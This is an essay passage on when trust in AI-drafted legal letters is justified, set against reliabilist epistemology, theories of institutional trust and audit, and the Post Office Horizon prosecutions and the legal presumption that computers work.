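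Such cases make a model's promises weak evidence of what it will do, but they do not prove that it is incapable of commitment, since people also make promises they cannot keep. A solicitor who offers to write in April presumably has a diary and expects to be at work. The café owner can presume something similar about a chatbot only if she knows how the firm has set it up. The firm can fix this particular problem by giving the chatbot a way to schedule messages, or by preventing it from offering to do so.

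*Trusting Conversational Artificial Intelligence in Mental Healthcare Provision* (2026) discusses a much lower requirement, set by the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh. On this view, people trust agents that appear trustworthy and play the social game well, without evaluating their motives or character. Conversational AI can meet both conditions. This may accurately describe how many users behave, but it gives them no reason to think their trust is well placed. Someone can appear trustworthy without being so, as Zholia Alemi did for more than 20 years.

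In *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, Donati argues that we should neither dismiss trust in autonomous agents as misplaced nor apply theories of "genuine" trust to them. In *Credible LLMs*, Löschke (2025) proposes judging language models by their credibility rather than their trustworthiness. This suits the café owner quite well, since she needs to know whether to believe the letter.

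### When it is reasonable to stop checking

An unquestioning attitude may be wise or foolish. Nguyen separates what trust is from why someone came to trust, and his toddler, who eats whatever he is given, trusts without having any reasons. Nguyen also warns of a new kind of gullibility, in which people build every new technology into their thinking without asking how it might change them. He does not recommend constant suspicion, because nobody has time for it. But trust is efficient because it removes checks, and removing them also lets errors pass from one person or machine to the next.

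Ferrario and colleagues suggest that a sensible decision should take into account the probability that the system succeeds, the benefit if it does, the harm if it fails, and the cost of checking. Suppose the café owner could pay a solicitor £150 for a second opinion that is always right, and that a wrong letter would again cost her £5,000. If the error rate on notice periods is 2 per cent, the second opinion would save her £100 on average, which is less than it costs. If the error rate on foreign workers is 20 per cent, it would save her £1,000 on average, and she should pay the solicitor. She can reasonably stop questioning the firm about notice periods but not about foreign workers. Nguyen's definition allows for this, since people trust a source of information within a particular domain.

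*Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* defines trust as a measure of how efficient appropriate reliance is, given the resources people spend on monitoring and what they expect to gain. Under this definition, all reliance involves some trust. This is convenient for an organisation deciding how much to spend on checks, but it gives up the sharp distinction between trust and reliance that most philosophers wanted to preserve.

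The calculation needs an error rate, which the café owner does not have. Ilgner's climbers see at once whether the rope holds, so by the time they are bored they have seen it hold many times. A client may become just as comfortable after fifty letters without having learned whether any of them was correct, because a wrong notice period may be discovered only if a waiter complains.

A model's error rate can also change after people have stopped checking its work. If a new version raised the error rate on notice periods from 2 to 5 per cent, the expected loss would rise to £250 and the solicitor would be worth paying. But a client who no longer questioned the letters would have no reason to recalculate. Ferrario and colleagues point out that developers retrain many systems regularly, so the same customer may get a different result on a different day. They think a program that learns is less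 trustworthy than one that does not, unless someone sufficiently controls the learning.

One remedy is to question the model in general while accepting its individual answers. Nguyen imagines a scientist who studies the failings of human memory but never doubts her own recollection of breakfast, and he counts her as trusting her memory. The law firm could similarly give most letters a quick look, thoroughly check 100 letters on notice periods each month, and check more whenever the developer releases a new version. It would expect two mistakes in the sample at the old error rate and five at the new one. If it treated five or more mistakes as a sign that the rate had risen, it would get a false alarm in about one month in twenty at the old rate. It would also miss a real rise to the new rate in the first month more than four times in ten.

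Under Ferrario and colleagues' definition, a firm that gathers this information is controlling the model rather than simply trusting it. The café owner can still trust the letters without checking them herself, but that trust is reasonable only if the firm examines the sample and acts on what it finds.

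## The view that a reliable process justifies belief in its outputs

From a sample of 100 checked letters, the firm can estimate how often its letters on notice periods are right. The estimate does not depend on what the model understands or on whether anyone at the firm means well. Philosophers called process reliabilists think that whether a belief is justified depends on how often the process that formed it produces true beliefs.

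### Process reliabilism

The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs. Conee and Feldman (1998) quote his supporting examples in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. People regard beliefs as justified when they come from perception, memory, good reasoning or introspection, which usually produce true beliefs, but not when they come from wishful thinking, guesswork or hasty generalisation, which often produce false ones.

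A reliable process can still go wrong, so a justified belief may be false. The believer also does not need to know that the process is reliable. Suppose two café owners receive identical letters from different firms. The first owner's firm is right about notice periods 98 per cent of the time and the second's 60 per cent, but neither owner knows these figures. On Goldman's theory, the first owner is justified in believing her letter and the second is not, although they have the same evidence and feel equally sure. Philosophers call such a theory externalist because justification can depend on facts the believer does not know.

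Externalism explains how children and animals can have justified beliefs without studying their own eyesight. But it does not help either café owner find out which position she is in. In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) argues that language models can pass on information reliably but cannot supply reflective justification, which requires understanding the grounds for a claim. Hila worries that people who settle for reliable answers will understand less and become worse at their jobs. The firm's employee should mind this, though a café owner may not, since she hired the firm to avoid learning employment law.

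### Computational reliabilism

Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, has adapted Goldman's theory to computers. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, began with scientific simulations, which are opaque, meaning that nobody can follow all the steps that lead to a result. Someone who understands the hardware could justify every step of a program that prints "hello world", but a large simulation has far too many steps. If justification required checking them all, scientists would have no right to believe most of their results. Similarly, mathematicians cannot test a claim about every whole number one at a time, so they use general methods of proof. Durán and Formanek look for support in four sources outside the computation: verification and validation of the simulation, analysis of its robustness, the history of which methods have worked, and expert knowledge.

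In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to algorithms in general, including machine learning. A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm gives true outputs most of the time, where "true" means adequate for the purpose. Durán adds that reliability is a tendency and not merely a track record, so fifty correct letters in a row would not make a firm reliable if it had been lucky. To achieve reliability, people must specify, code and maintain the algorithm using "reliability indicators", his term for methods, measurements and practices that give reason to think it works.

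Durán contrasts this with justification by transparency, the view that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if someone has shown how the algorithm got to it from the input. LIME, for example, is a tool that estimates which features of a case drove a program's prediction. If the program predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. This could help a doctor notice a foolish prediction, but it doesn't show how often the program's predictions of flu are correct. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) adds that such tools only approximate a model's reasoning, and that in some studies they gave reassuring explanations for the outputs of untrained models.

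Durán sorts the indicators into three types. One of them, technical performance, covers accuracy, error handling, testing and maintenance. His example of failure is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses. The makers had not tested it thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to prevent a software fault from causing harm.

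Scientific practice concerns how well an algorithm incorporates the knowledge of its field. BenevolentAI, a system for finding drugs, identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. It used a map of known relations between diseases, genes and drugs, so its users could connect the suggestion with established biology. Durán imagines a second version that has none of this knowledge and reaches the same drug by finding patterns in data. He thinks researchers would not be justified in believing its suggestion at face value, but could be after clinical trials.

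The social construction of reliability is Durán's term for the process by which communities test, debate and accept or reject an algorithm's results. After the announcement about baricitinib, other researchers warned that the drug could weaken the body's response to viruses and might harm patients with poor immunity. The team that had suggested the drug largely accepted this limit, and research on it continued. Durán also gives the example of a program that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The finding was statistically accurate, but doctors had wrongly assumed that the program was comparing patients who received the same care. A hospital that sent asthmatics home because of the rating might have endangered them.

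Durán considers good technical performance and sound scientific practice necessary but not sufficient. He admits that he has not settled how much weight each indicator should have or what to do when they conflict. This is a serious gap for a firm that wants a verdict on its model, because if the model scores well on legal tests but lawyers distrust it, two competent assessors could apply his theory and disagree. Acceptance by a community seems relevant only if the community is good at finding errors, since an enthusiastic profession could accept a bad program.

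### The face classifier

Durán's main argument against relying on accuracy alone uses the example of a program that classified people as criminals or non-criminals by their faces. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had convictions or were wanted for crimes. The network scored 0.954 on a measure called AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen "criminal" a higher score than a randomly chosen "non-criminal". Durán takes this to mean that about 95 per cent of the labels were correct, which is not quite what AUC measures, but his argument depends only on the network being very accurate.

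Wu and Zhang tried to rule out that the network had merely memorised the photographs. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, about chance level. They also considered problems such as lighting and clothing. Confident in the result, they announced a "law of normality" for the faces of non-criminals.

Durán replies that nobody is justified in believing from a man's face that he is a criminal, however accurate the network is. Ptolemy's astronomy also predicted well, although it put the Earth at the centre and was wrong about how the planets move. Developers can raise a program's accuracy by selecting data and adjusting settings. Whether someone counts as a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances. The network had some good technical indicators, but it took none of these circumstances into account and had no connection to what is known about crime.

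Durán also thinks transparency would not have exposed the mistake. He argues that showing which facial features led to a label would only describe how the network worked, and that using this description to justify the label would be circular. This seems to dismiss transparency too quickly, because if an explanation showed that the network was responding to the curve of a man's mouth, most people would take that as a good reason to ignore the network. Durán concedes in a footnote that a defender of transparency could make a similar reply.

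The case is also awkward for Durán's own theory. He defines a reliable algorithm as one whose outputs are true most of the time, and the network seems to have met that standard on the photographs in the collection. A reliabilist can avoid the problem by asking how the network would perform elsewhere. Suppose, for simplicity, that it labels 95 per cent of each group correctly. In the collection, about 93 per cent of the people it labelled criminals would be in the criminal group. But if the police used it in a town where 1 per cent of 10,000 residents were criminals, it would flag 95 of the 100 criminals and 495 of the 9,900 others, so only about 16 per cent of its accusations would be true. On this reading, the missing indicators matter because such indicators are evidence of how a program will perform outside the test. If Durán would reject the network even if its accusations were nearly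 always true, he is requiring something besides reliability, and Goldman's theory does not explain what.

### Relying on instruments

The café owner has seen none of Durán's indicators. But people read thermometers without knowing who tested them, and it would be odd to call all their beliefs about temperature unjustified. *Epistemically engineered environments* (Goldberg, 2017) explains this by the social practices that surround instruments. These practices include norms, such as that a thermometer should be readable and accurate. Someone familiar with the practices can reasonably infer that people are probably following the norms, even if she knows nothing about the particular instrument.

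The expectations involved are more than predictions. Dixon (2025), in *Towards informational social epistemology*, summarises Goldberg's view that people are entitled to expect certain things of one another, such as that a doctor will know current best practice. Goldberg holds a technology's makers responsible for it, as in his explanation of why people feel betrayed by a phone. Dixon partly disagrees, arguing that technologies can themselves be accountable, though not responsible, for their effects on what people know. In practice, holding a search engine accountable means evaluating it and correcting its faults, which people would have to do anyway.

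In an example from Bertrand Russell, someone looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Philosophers usually treat her belief about the time as justified and true, but not as knowledge. On Goldberg's account, whether her belief is justified depends on whether people are entitled to expect someone to monitor clocks in case they stop. If they are, the failure to monitor this clock defeats her justification, even though she has no idea that it has stopped.

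Under this test, whether the client was justified in believing a wrong letter depends on how the mistake happened. If the employee approved the letter without reading it, the firm failed to do what the client was entitled to expect, so her belief was unjustified. If everyone worked carefully and the mistake was one that a well-run firm sometimes makes, her belief was justified but false. Goldberg also says that users are entitled to expect to hear about innovations that affect how they use an instrument. A developer that changes a model without telling the firm seems to violate this expectation.

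However, a thermometer may be a poor comparison. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that the usual grounds for relying on instruments do not apply to deep-learning models, the large neural networks behind current AI. A Geiger counter is reliable because radiation causes a charge in its tube, and a simulation is reliable because it carries out mathematical procedures that scientists understand. A deep-learning model has no such causal link to what it describes, and nobody can state the general rules it follows. Good test results do not make up for this, because models that do equally well in tests can behave very differently in use, and cases that are rare in the test may be common in the world.

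Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on these models and concludes that philosophers need a new account of why. A strict reliabilist could answer that a model may be reliable even if nobody can explain its success. But Duede's point weakens the comparison with thermometers, because makers who cannot predict when their model will fail can promise less than thermometer makers can. A client can still expect the model's makers to test it, monitor it and warn her about known weaknesses.

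### Human–AI teams

In the firm's case, a model and an employee produce the letter together. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) applies computational reliabilism to this kind of team. On this view, a third party, such as a patient or client, is justified in accepting the team's prediction if and only if the interaction between the human and the AI is reliable for that task. The model can be unreliable on its own as long as the procedure limits its influence, for example by sending doubtful cases for review.

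The paper's new indicator is complementarity, which a team achieves when it makes fewer errors than either the human or the AI would alone. If the employee alone would get 5 per cent of notice periods wrong, the model alone 6 per cent, and the two together 2 per cent, the gain is 3 percentage points over the employee alone. In symbols, the gain is Δ = min(L<sub>H</sub>, L<sub>AI</sub>) − L<sub>HAI</sub>, where each L is an error rate. The net gain is Δ − λc, where c is the effort the teamwork requires and λ is the smallest improvement per unit of effort that the organisation considers worthwhile. If review takes 1.5 minutes a letter and the firm requires at least one percentage point per minute, the net gain is 1.5 points. If review took four minutes, the net gain would be negative.

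Complementarity is only one piece of evidence about a team. Two parties who are wrong 50 and 45 per cent of the time would achieve it if together they were wrong 40 per cent of the time, but no client should rely on them. A perfect model could never be part of a complementary team, because no team could do better than the model alone. Ferrario and colleagues therefore also want evidence on matters such as training, monitoring and the handling of updates.

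The proposal's main value is that it requires firms to measure whether a human and an AI do better together, which they might otherwise assume. In a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies, cited in the proposal, human-AI teams did not on average outperform the better of the human and the AI, and they did worse on prediction tasks. To find out whether its own team is better, the firm would need to record the employee's answer before she sees the AI's draft, along with the draft, the final letter and the correct answer. Even then, the firm would learn how accurate past letters were, but not whether today's is right.

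### Which process has to be reliable?

All these versions of reliabilism assume that people can say which process produced a belief. Conee and Feldman argue that they cannot, a difficulty known as the generality problem. In their example, Smith looks out of her window and sees a maple tree. Only a type of process can have a success rate, and so be reliable, but the single event in Smith's eyes and brain belongs to countless types, such as seeing, identifying trees by the shape of their leaves, and classifying a tree through a solid obstruction (the window). These types have very different success rates.

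The café owner's letter also belongs to many types. Suppose her waiter has a seasonal contract, and the success rates are as follows.

| Type of process | Right answers |
|---|---|
| The model's drafts on all employment questions | 85% |
| The model's drafts on notice periods | 94% |
| The firm's reviewed letters on all questions | 93% |
| The firm's reviewed letters on notice periods | 98% |
| The firm's reviewed letters on notice periods for seasonal workers | 75% |

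All five descriptions of how her letter came about are accurate, but if justification requires a success rate of 95 per cent, her belief is justified only on the fourth. Until reliabilists specify which description counts, their theory does not determine whether her belief is justified.

Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution to the generality problem. It must follow a principle, because choosing a process type case by case to get the desired answer is like explaining every horse race by saying that the winner was "the suitable type of horse". It must give plausible verdicts. And it must not rely on another theory of justification, for example by making "belief based on adequate evidence" the relevant type. They examine proposals based on common sense, psychology and context, and conclude that the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak".

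Choosing the narrowest type does not work either. Conee and Feldman imagine Jones, who believes that nine is the magic number for elms. He counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm. Only elm leaves look exactly like this one, so a process that goes from this exact appearance to the belief "elm" is always right, even though Jones's method is nonsense. Likewise, a program that answered "thirty days" to every question would be perfectly reliable on the café owner's exact question if that answer happened to be correct.

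Real cases have the same difficulty. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* points out that a medical program might be more reliable than doctors across the whole population but less reliable in a local community or for a particular disease, with no obvious reason to prefer one comparison. Durán gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the judgement of local doctors, and he concludes that an algorithm may be reliable in one place and not in another. Updates add to the difficulty, because if the developer replaces the model in May, the firm must decide whether the letters from April were produced by the same process.

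One reply is that other theories have the problem too. Kampa notes in *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem* that Goldman raised it himself in 1979 and that some philosophers now think it affects every major theory of justification. That may be true, but it does not tell the café owner which row to use. Another reply, from Frederick Schmitt, is that people have intuitions about which processes are relevant. Conee and Feldman answer that "relevant process" is a technical term, so nobody has intuitions about it. People do have intuitions about whether a belief is justified, but reliabilism was supposed to explain those.

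A more practical answer is to use the narrowest type that is known to affect accuracy and has enough results to assess. The firm knows that contracts differ, so it should assess letters about seasonal workers separately if it can. But if only four of the 100 letters it samples each month concern these workers, it would find no mistakes in those four about one month in three, even at a success rate of 75 per cent. It would need to check more of them to judge their accuracy. This is sensible advice for a firm, but it makes the right type depend on the available evidence. Conee and Feldman could fairly object that justification then depends on evidence, when reliability was supposed to explain it.

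### From a success rate to a single letter

Even if everyone agreed that the relevant success rate was 99 per cent, some philosophers would deny that the rate alone justifies believing a particular output. Someone who holds one ticket in a lottery of 1,000 has a 99.9 per cent chance of losing, yet many people would hesitate to say that she knows she will lose or should simply believe it. If she then reads in a newspaper that another number has won, she can believe that she lost, even if the newspaper misprints one result in 100. The newspaper is right less often than a prediction that her ticket will lose, but it seems to give her a better reason for belief.

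Philosophers have offered several explanations, often with courts in mind. Judith Jarvis Thomson considered whether a court should hold a taxi company liable for an accident merely because it owns most of the taxis in town. She thought the court needed evidence with a suitable causal connection to the accident, such as a witness who saw the taxi. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher ask whether the evidence is sensitive, meaning that it would probably have been different if the claim were false. If another company's taxi had caused the accident, the witness would probably have described that taxi, but the first company's market share would have been the same. Martin Smith asks whether an error would need a special explanation. A false newspaper report would need one, such as a misprint, but a winning lottery ticket would not.

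By these standards, the firm's success rate resembles the lottery odds, because it would be the same whether or not the café owner's letter was one of the few wrong ones. But she also has the letter itself, and its content may depend on what the law is. If the notice period were sixty days, the model's training texts would probably have given sixty, and so would the draft. That would make the letter sensitive to the facts, though less so if the law changed after training or if the model was guessing. Smith's test is harder to pass, because software can pick the wrong token "sixty" at a probability of 20 per cent without malfunctioning, and the error then needs no more explanation than a winning lottery ticket does.

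Reliabilists can accept that the ticket holder is justified in believing she will lose and deny only that she knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global reliability, a method's success across many uses, from local reliability, its success in situations closely linked to the one in question. Goldman's 1986 account of knowledge requires both. The ticket holder's method is globally reliable but not locally reliable, because she would believe the same thing if her ticket were about to win. Reliabilists can also point out that eyesight and memory sometimes fail, so a theory that rejected every fallible source would leave people with few justified beliefs.

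These replies are good enough for many decisions. The café owner can weigh the harm a wrong letter could do against the price of a second opinion without deciding whether to believe the letter outright. The objection matters more when someone accuses or punishes an individual. Even if a better face classifier were right about 99 per cent of the people it flagged, a man arrested because it flagged him could reasonably complain that the police had no evidence about him in particular. The objection also affects what the firm should write, since "the notice period is thirty days" is a stronger claim than "letters like this one are nearly always right".

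Checking the individual letter can meet the objection if the check would probably have had a different result had the letter been wrong. An employee who compares the figure with the current statute is making this kind of check. If she misses a mistake, there will be an explanation, such as a misreading or an outdated copy of the law. An employee who glances at the tone and approves every letter is not making this kind of check, because she would have approved "sixty days" as well. A second model that reads the draft falls somewhere in between, since its verdict depends on the letter but may itself be a guess. For letters outside the monthly sample, the sample only supports the success rate.

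The café owner usually does not see the check. She may know only that the firm checks its letters and rarely misses a mistake, which is another success rate. Ferrario and colleagues acknowledge a similar worry about whether justification passes from a team to the people who use its results, and recommend that organisations publish how the team works and how well it performs. This information would help the café owner judge the firm, but it would not give her evidence about her own letter. If the employee signed a statement that she had looked up the figure, the café owner would at least have a person's word about that letter. A reference to the section of the statute would be better, because the café owner could read it herself.

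## The view that every safeguard must itself be trusted

The employee's signed statement helps the café owner only if she can trust the employee. The firm could ask a partner to recheck some of the signed letters, but then the owner has to trust the partner. People who hold the most sceptical of the four positions think she will always have to trust someone, however many checks the firm adds. They can accept that checks reduce error, but they deny that checks can replace trust, because somebody has to carry out each check honestly and competently, and the client usually cannot tell whether they did.

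### Trust in systems

Sociologists came to this problem by asking how people in large societies can depend on strangers. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguished trust in persons from system trust, which is confidence that a system such as money will go on working. A shopkeeper can accept a banknote without having an opinion of the customer or the central bank's governor, because she assumes that other people will accept it from her. Since she cannot inspect the banking system, she also has to trust its internal controls. Susan Shapiro's *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (1987) quotes Luhmann's remark that controlling trust has to be someone's main occupation, and that everybody else must rely on that specialist.

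Anthony Giddens, a British sociologist, used the term "abstract systems" in *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990) for money and for bodies of expert knowledge such as medicine and engineering. Laypeople meet these systems at "access points", where they deal with a representative. Airline passengers cannot judge how well an engine has been maintained, but they notice whether the cabin crew seem calm. Giddens thought such meetings could strengthen or weaken trust in the whole system. The café owner's access point might be the employee who answers the firm's telephone. A confident voice may reassure her, but it is poor evidence that anyone checked the figure in her letter against the statute.

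### Shapiro's paradox

Shapiro studied what she calls impersonal trust, in which people hand over money, authority or responsibility to others whose work they can neither specify in advance nor judge afterwards. People entrust their savings to strangers at an unfamiliar branch of their bank, or their lives to strangers in a hospital emergency room. Many do so because they count on what Shapiro calls the guardians of trust, which include rules against conflicts of interest, licensing bodies that decide who may practise, auditors and inspectors, and insurers who pay if something goes wrong.

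Paradoxically, the guardians are in the same position as the people they guard against. An auditor knows more than the investors who depend on the audit, works out of their sight and has to use discretion. Auditors can therefore be careless, take bribes or claim to detect more than they can. An insurer promises to pay years later and may have no money by then. When a guardian fails, people usually appoint another to watch the first, which means trusting somebody new. Shapiro answers the question of who guards the guardians with "Trust does", and she compares adding more guardians to throwing good money after bad.

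Her most specific worry is about guardians paid by the organisations they check. An accounting firm may earn half its revenue or more from a single client, so an honest but unfavourable report could ruin the firm. Bond issuers likewise pay the agencies that rate their bonds. The financial crisis of 2007–08 later supported this part of her argument, as many mortgage securities that the agencies had given top ratings collapsed.

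A guardian can also make people less careful. Shapiro describes swindlers who told investors that an insurance company guaranteed their money. The insurer had no assets, but it had an impressive name and a logo resembling that of the American deposit insurance agency. Cautious investors who might have stayed away from an uninsured scheme put their money in. An honest firm could unintentionally have a similar effect. If it prints "checked by an employment specialist" on every letter, some clients will act on a letter they would otherwise have taken to a solicitor. If the check is poor, they will be worse off than if the letter had no label.

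Tighter control also has drawbacks. People hire experts because they don't know enough to direct the work themselves, so rules that remove an expert's discretion remove part of what they are paying for. A checklist that makes the employee spend her ninety seconds on the spelling of names and the format of citations leaves her less time to notice that a waiter has an unusual contract.

Most of Shapiro's examples come from American finance in the 1980s, and she admits that she generalises very broadly. She also asks why people so rarely take the opportunities for abuse that she describes. Her argument establishes that every guardian could fail, but not how often guardians do. If most auditors and insurers do their jobs, a client may reasonably depend on them even though nobody can guarantee that any particular one will.

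### Guarantees and audits

The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, agrees that nobody has a complete answer to the question of who guards the guardians, but she does not treat this as a failure. People need trust because all guarantees are incomplete, and they do not need it where they have proof. A café owner who refused to trust any firm without a full guarantee would therefore be asking for something that would make trust unnecessary. She can instead place her trust carefully, as people do when they trust a family doctor with a sore throat but not with a heart attack.

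O'Neill was speaking in the BBC's Reith Lectures after two decades in which British governments had imposed targets, inspections and league tables on schools, hospitals and the police. She thought these controls often damaged the work they were meant to improve. Officials choose indicators partly because they are easy to measure, and people then work towards them. A school has a reason to pick the exam board with the easiest papers, and a hospital can shorten its waiting list by favouring quick procedures over urgent ones.

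She also argues that public trust should have recovered if the controls worked, but reports of mistrust had grown. Earlier in the same lectures, however, she warns against taking such reports at face value. People tell pollsters that they distrust water companies and hospitals, but they still drink the water and wait for operations. Her argument about incentives is the better reason to doubt the controls, because it does not depend on polls.

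O'Neill borrows the phrase "audit explosion" from Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Power argued that auditors often examine an organisation's internal controls because the work itself is hard to examine. The organisation then has a reason to produce records that are easy to audit, and the audit can become a ritual that reassures people but tests very little.

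The law firm could easily end up with such a ritual. Suppose the employee has to tick a box marked "citations verified" on each of the month's 1,000 letters. An auditor who counts the boxes will find 1,000 ticks and report full compliance. But the employee spent ninety seconds on each letter, or 25 hours in total, and if proper verification takes ten minutes a letter, she would have needed about 167. An auditor who looked at her timesheet would see that something was wrong, and one who redid fifty letters would learn roughly how many contained mistakes. Power's charge applies to the auditor who counts ticks. It is a reason to ask what an auditor examined, including in audits of AI developers, but not to give up auditing.

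### The Post Office Horizon case

The British Post Office's prosecutions of its branch managers show how a whole set of safeguards can fail together. Sub-postmasters are mostly self-employed people who run local branches under contract to the state-owned Post Office. From 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a Fujitsu computer system. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office demanded that sub-postmasters make up these shortfalls and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting.

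Courts reportedly convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The rate rose from about eight a year to more than fifty. Someone who trusted Horizon could conclude that it was exposing thefts that paper accounts had hidden, but faulty software would produce the same figures. Only examining the software could settle which explanation was right.

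Until 2000, English law barred computer evidence unless the party relying on it showed that the computer had been working properly (section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984). In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing this rule. The Post Office had argued for repeal and, according to the Law Gazette, "got its way". Courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it was not. The barrister Stephen Mason explains in *Evidence from computers* that the Commission relied on an older presumption about "mechanical instruments" and assumed that it would cover computers. The comparison was poor because an operator usually notices when a machine jams, while a software fault may affect a few transactions and leave no visible sign.

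Section 69 might not have saved many sub-postmasters from conviction. In *R v Shephard*, a shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills and central computer had been working. A Post Office manager could perhaps have given similar assurances about Horizon. Still, the rule would have required the Post Office to produce a witness whom the defence could question.

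After repeal, the defendants had to find the faults themselves. Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal* describes this as usually impossible and gives as an example the trial of Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey and went to prison in 2010 while pregnant. Sub-postmasters could see the totals on their own screens but not the records of errors elsewhere in the system. Many who rang the Horizon helpline, their access point in Giddens's sense, later recalled staff telling them that nobody else was having such problems.

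Prosecutors' duty to disclose material that might help the defence should have made up for this. But deliberate failures to disclose evidence kept sub-postmasters from challenging Horizon effectively, according to a Ministry of Justice statement quoted by BCS, the professional body for computing. The Post Office brought most of the cases as a private prosecutor, so the alleged victim also investigated the suspects and decided what the defence would see. An independent prosecutor might have been more sceptical, though the Crown Prosecution Service, which handles most criminal cases in England, also brought some Horizon cases.

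There were outside checks too. Computer Weekly published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009, but its readers could not test the software, and the convictions continued. The Post Office later hired the forensic accountants Second Sight to investigate. In 2015 it dismissed them and closed the mediation scheme for sub-postmasters, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. It then spent more than £100 million of public money fighting the sub-postmasters in the High Court. They won in December 2019, when the judge found that software errors could have caused the apparent shortfalls. In May 2024 Parliament passed an Act to quash the convictions.

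On paper, a sub-postmaster was protected by a court, a defence lawyer, a duty of disclosure, the press and a firm of investigators. Almost all of these depended on the Post Office for information. The defence lawyer could not challenge Horizon without its fault records, the court heard only what the lawyer could find, and the investigators worked under a contract that the Post Office could end. Another checker who had to ask the Post Office for the facts would probably have added little. The High Court case went differently largely because 555 claimants sued together, could pay for experts, and obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors.

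The Ministry of Justice drew a narrower lesson. In the statement that BCS quotes, it blamed the convictions on failures to examine and disclose evidence, which a change to the presumption would not prevent. This is partly right, since a dishonest prosecutor could still lie about whether a computer works. But the presumption made concealment more effective, because the Post Office did not have to prove that Horizon was reliable and could stay silent about its bugs.

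### The presumption since Horizon

The presumption is still in force. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a review with *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), which closed to submissions that April. Successive governments have defended the presumption by arguing that almost all criminal cases use some computer evidence, so requiring proof each time would cause long delays. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, drew the opposite conclusion in a speech included in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, arguing that the law can hardly leave computer evidence unexamined if it is so widely used.

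In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed to abolish the presumption. Under her amendment, courts could have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it or reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. This would have eased much of the worry about delay, because most text messages and bank records would have been admitted unchallenged. She withdrew the amendment after the minister indicated that the government would use court procedure rules instead. In the debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Arbuthnot listed countries with stricter rules. Germany, for example, requires systems to pass formal tests before courts rely on their output, and its criminal courts still function. Kidron asked how a defendant could challenge a system without access to it, which was the difficulty the sub-postmasters had faced.

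The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the procedure rules, approved a draft on 1 May 2026 for ministers to discuss with the peers involved. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) also record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked correctly. The draft encourages lawyers to comply with conditions already in statute, so it would not change the presumption that computers work correctly. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which the committee made in June, did not include even this modest change. Meanwhile, Lord Beamish told the Lords that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, the faulty system that some branches used before Horizon (Parallel Parliament transcript).

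The presumption fits AI models even worse than it fits Horizon. Horizon gave wrong totals when it malfunctioned, whereas a language model can produce a false statement without malfunctioning. Evidence that the model was operating correctly would therefore not show that its output was true. Probable Futures, a research project on AI in policing, proposed in its submission to the review that courts sort software into three tiers, with the closest scrutiny for complex probabilistic systems and the lightest for regulated devices that follow fixed rules. It also wanted prosecutors and their experts to carry the burden of proof.

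### Can the chain of checkers end?

The sceptical argument assumes that a client can reasonably trust a checker only if a further checker has approved the first. If that were true, the chain would never end and nobody could reasonably trust anyone. But the client may have other grounds for trust. The checker may lose money if she misses a mistake, or anyone may be able to repeat her work. With such grounds, the client can reasonably trust the checker without a further check. Although this does not guarantee that the checker is right, O'Neill would say that the client does not need a guarantee.

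One way to end the regress is to use checkers with different interests. The law firm's managers may prefer not to know about wrong letters, whereas an insurer that has to pay for them would like to find them early. Shapiro notes that insurers often inspect their policyholders, audit their books and require better record-keeping. However, an insurer loses money only on errors that lead to claims. Suppose 20 of the month's 1,000 letters are wrong and each wrong letter costs the client £5,000, but only one client in ten discovers the mistake and claims. Clients lose £100,000 and the insurer pays £10,000, so the insurer has no financial reason to spend more than £10,000 a month on preventing these mistakes.

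A reviewer whose interests oppose the organisation's is also useless without access and power. Nobody had a stronger motive to find Horizon's faults than the sub-postmasters, but they could not see the fault records. Second Sight could see more but could not stop the Post Office from dismissing it. For the café owner to rely on an outside reviewer, the reviewer should be able to open any letter, the firm should not be able to fire the reviewer for an unfavourable report, and somebody should have to act on the findings.

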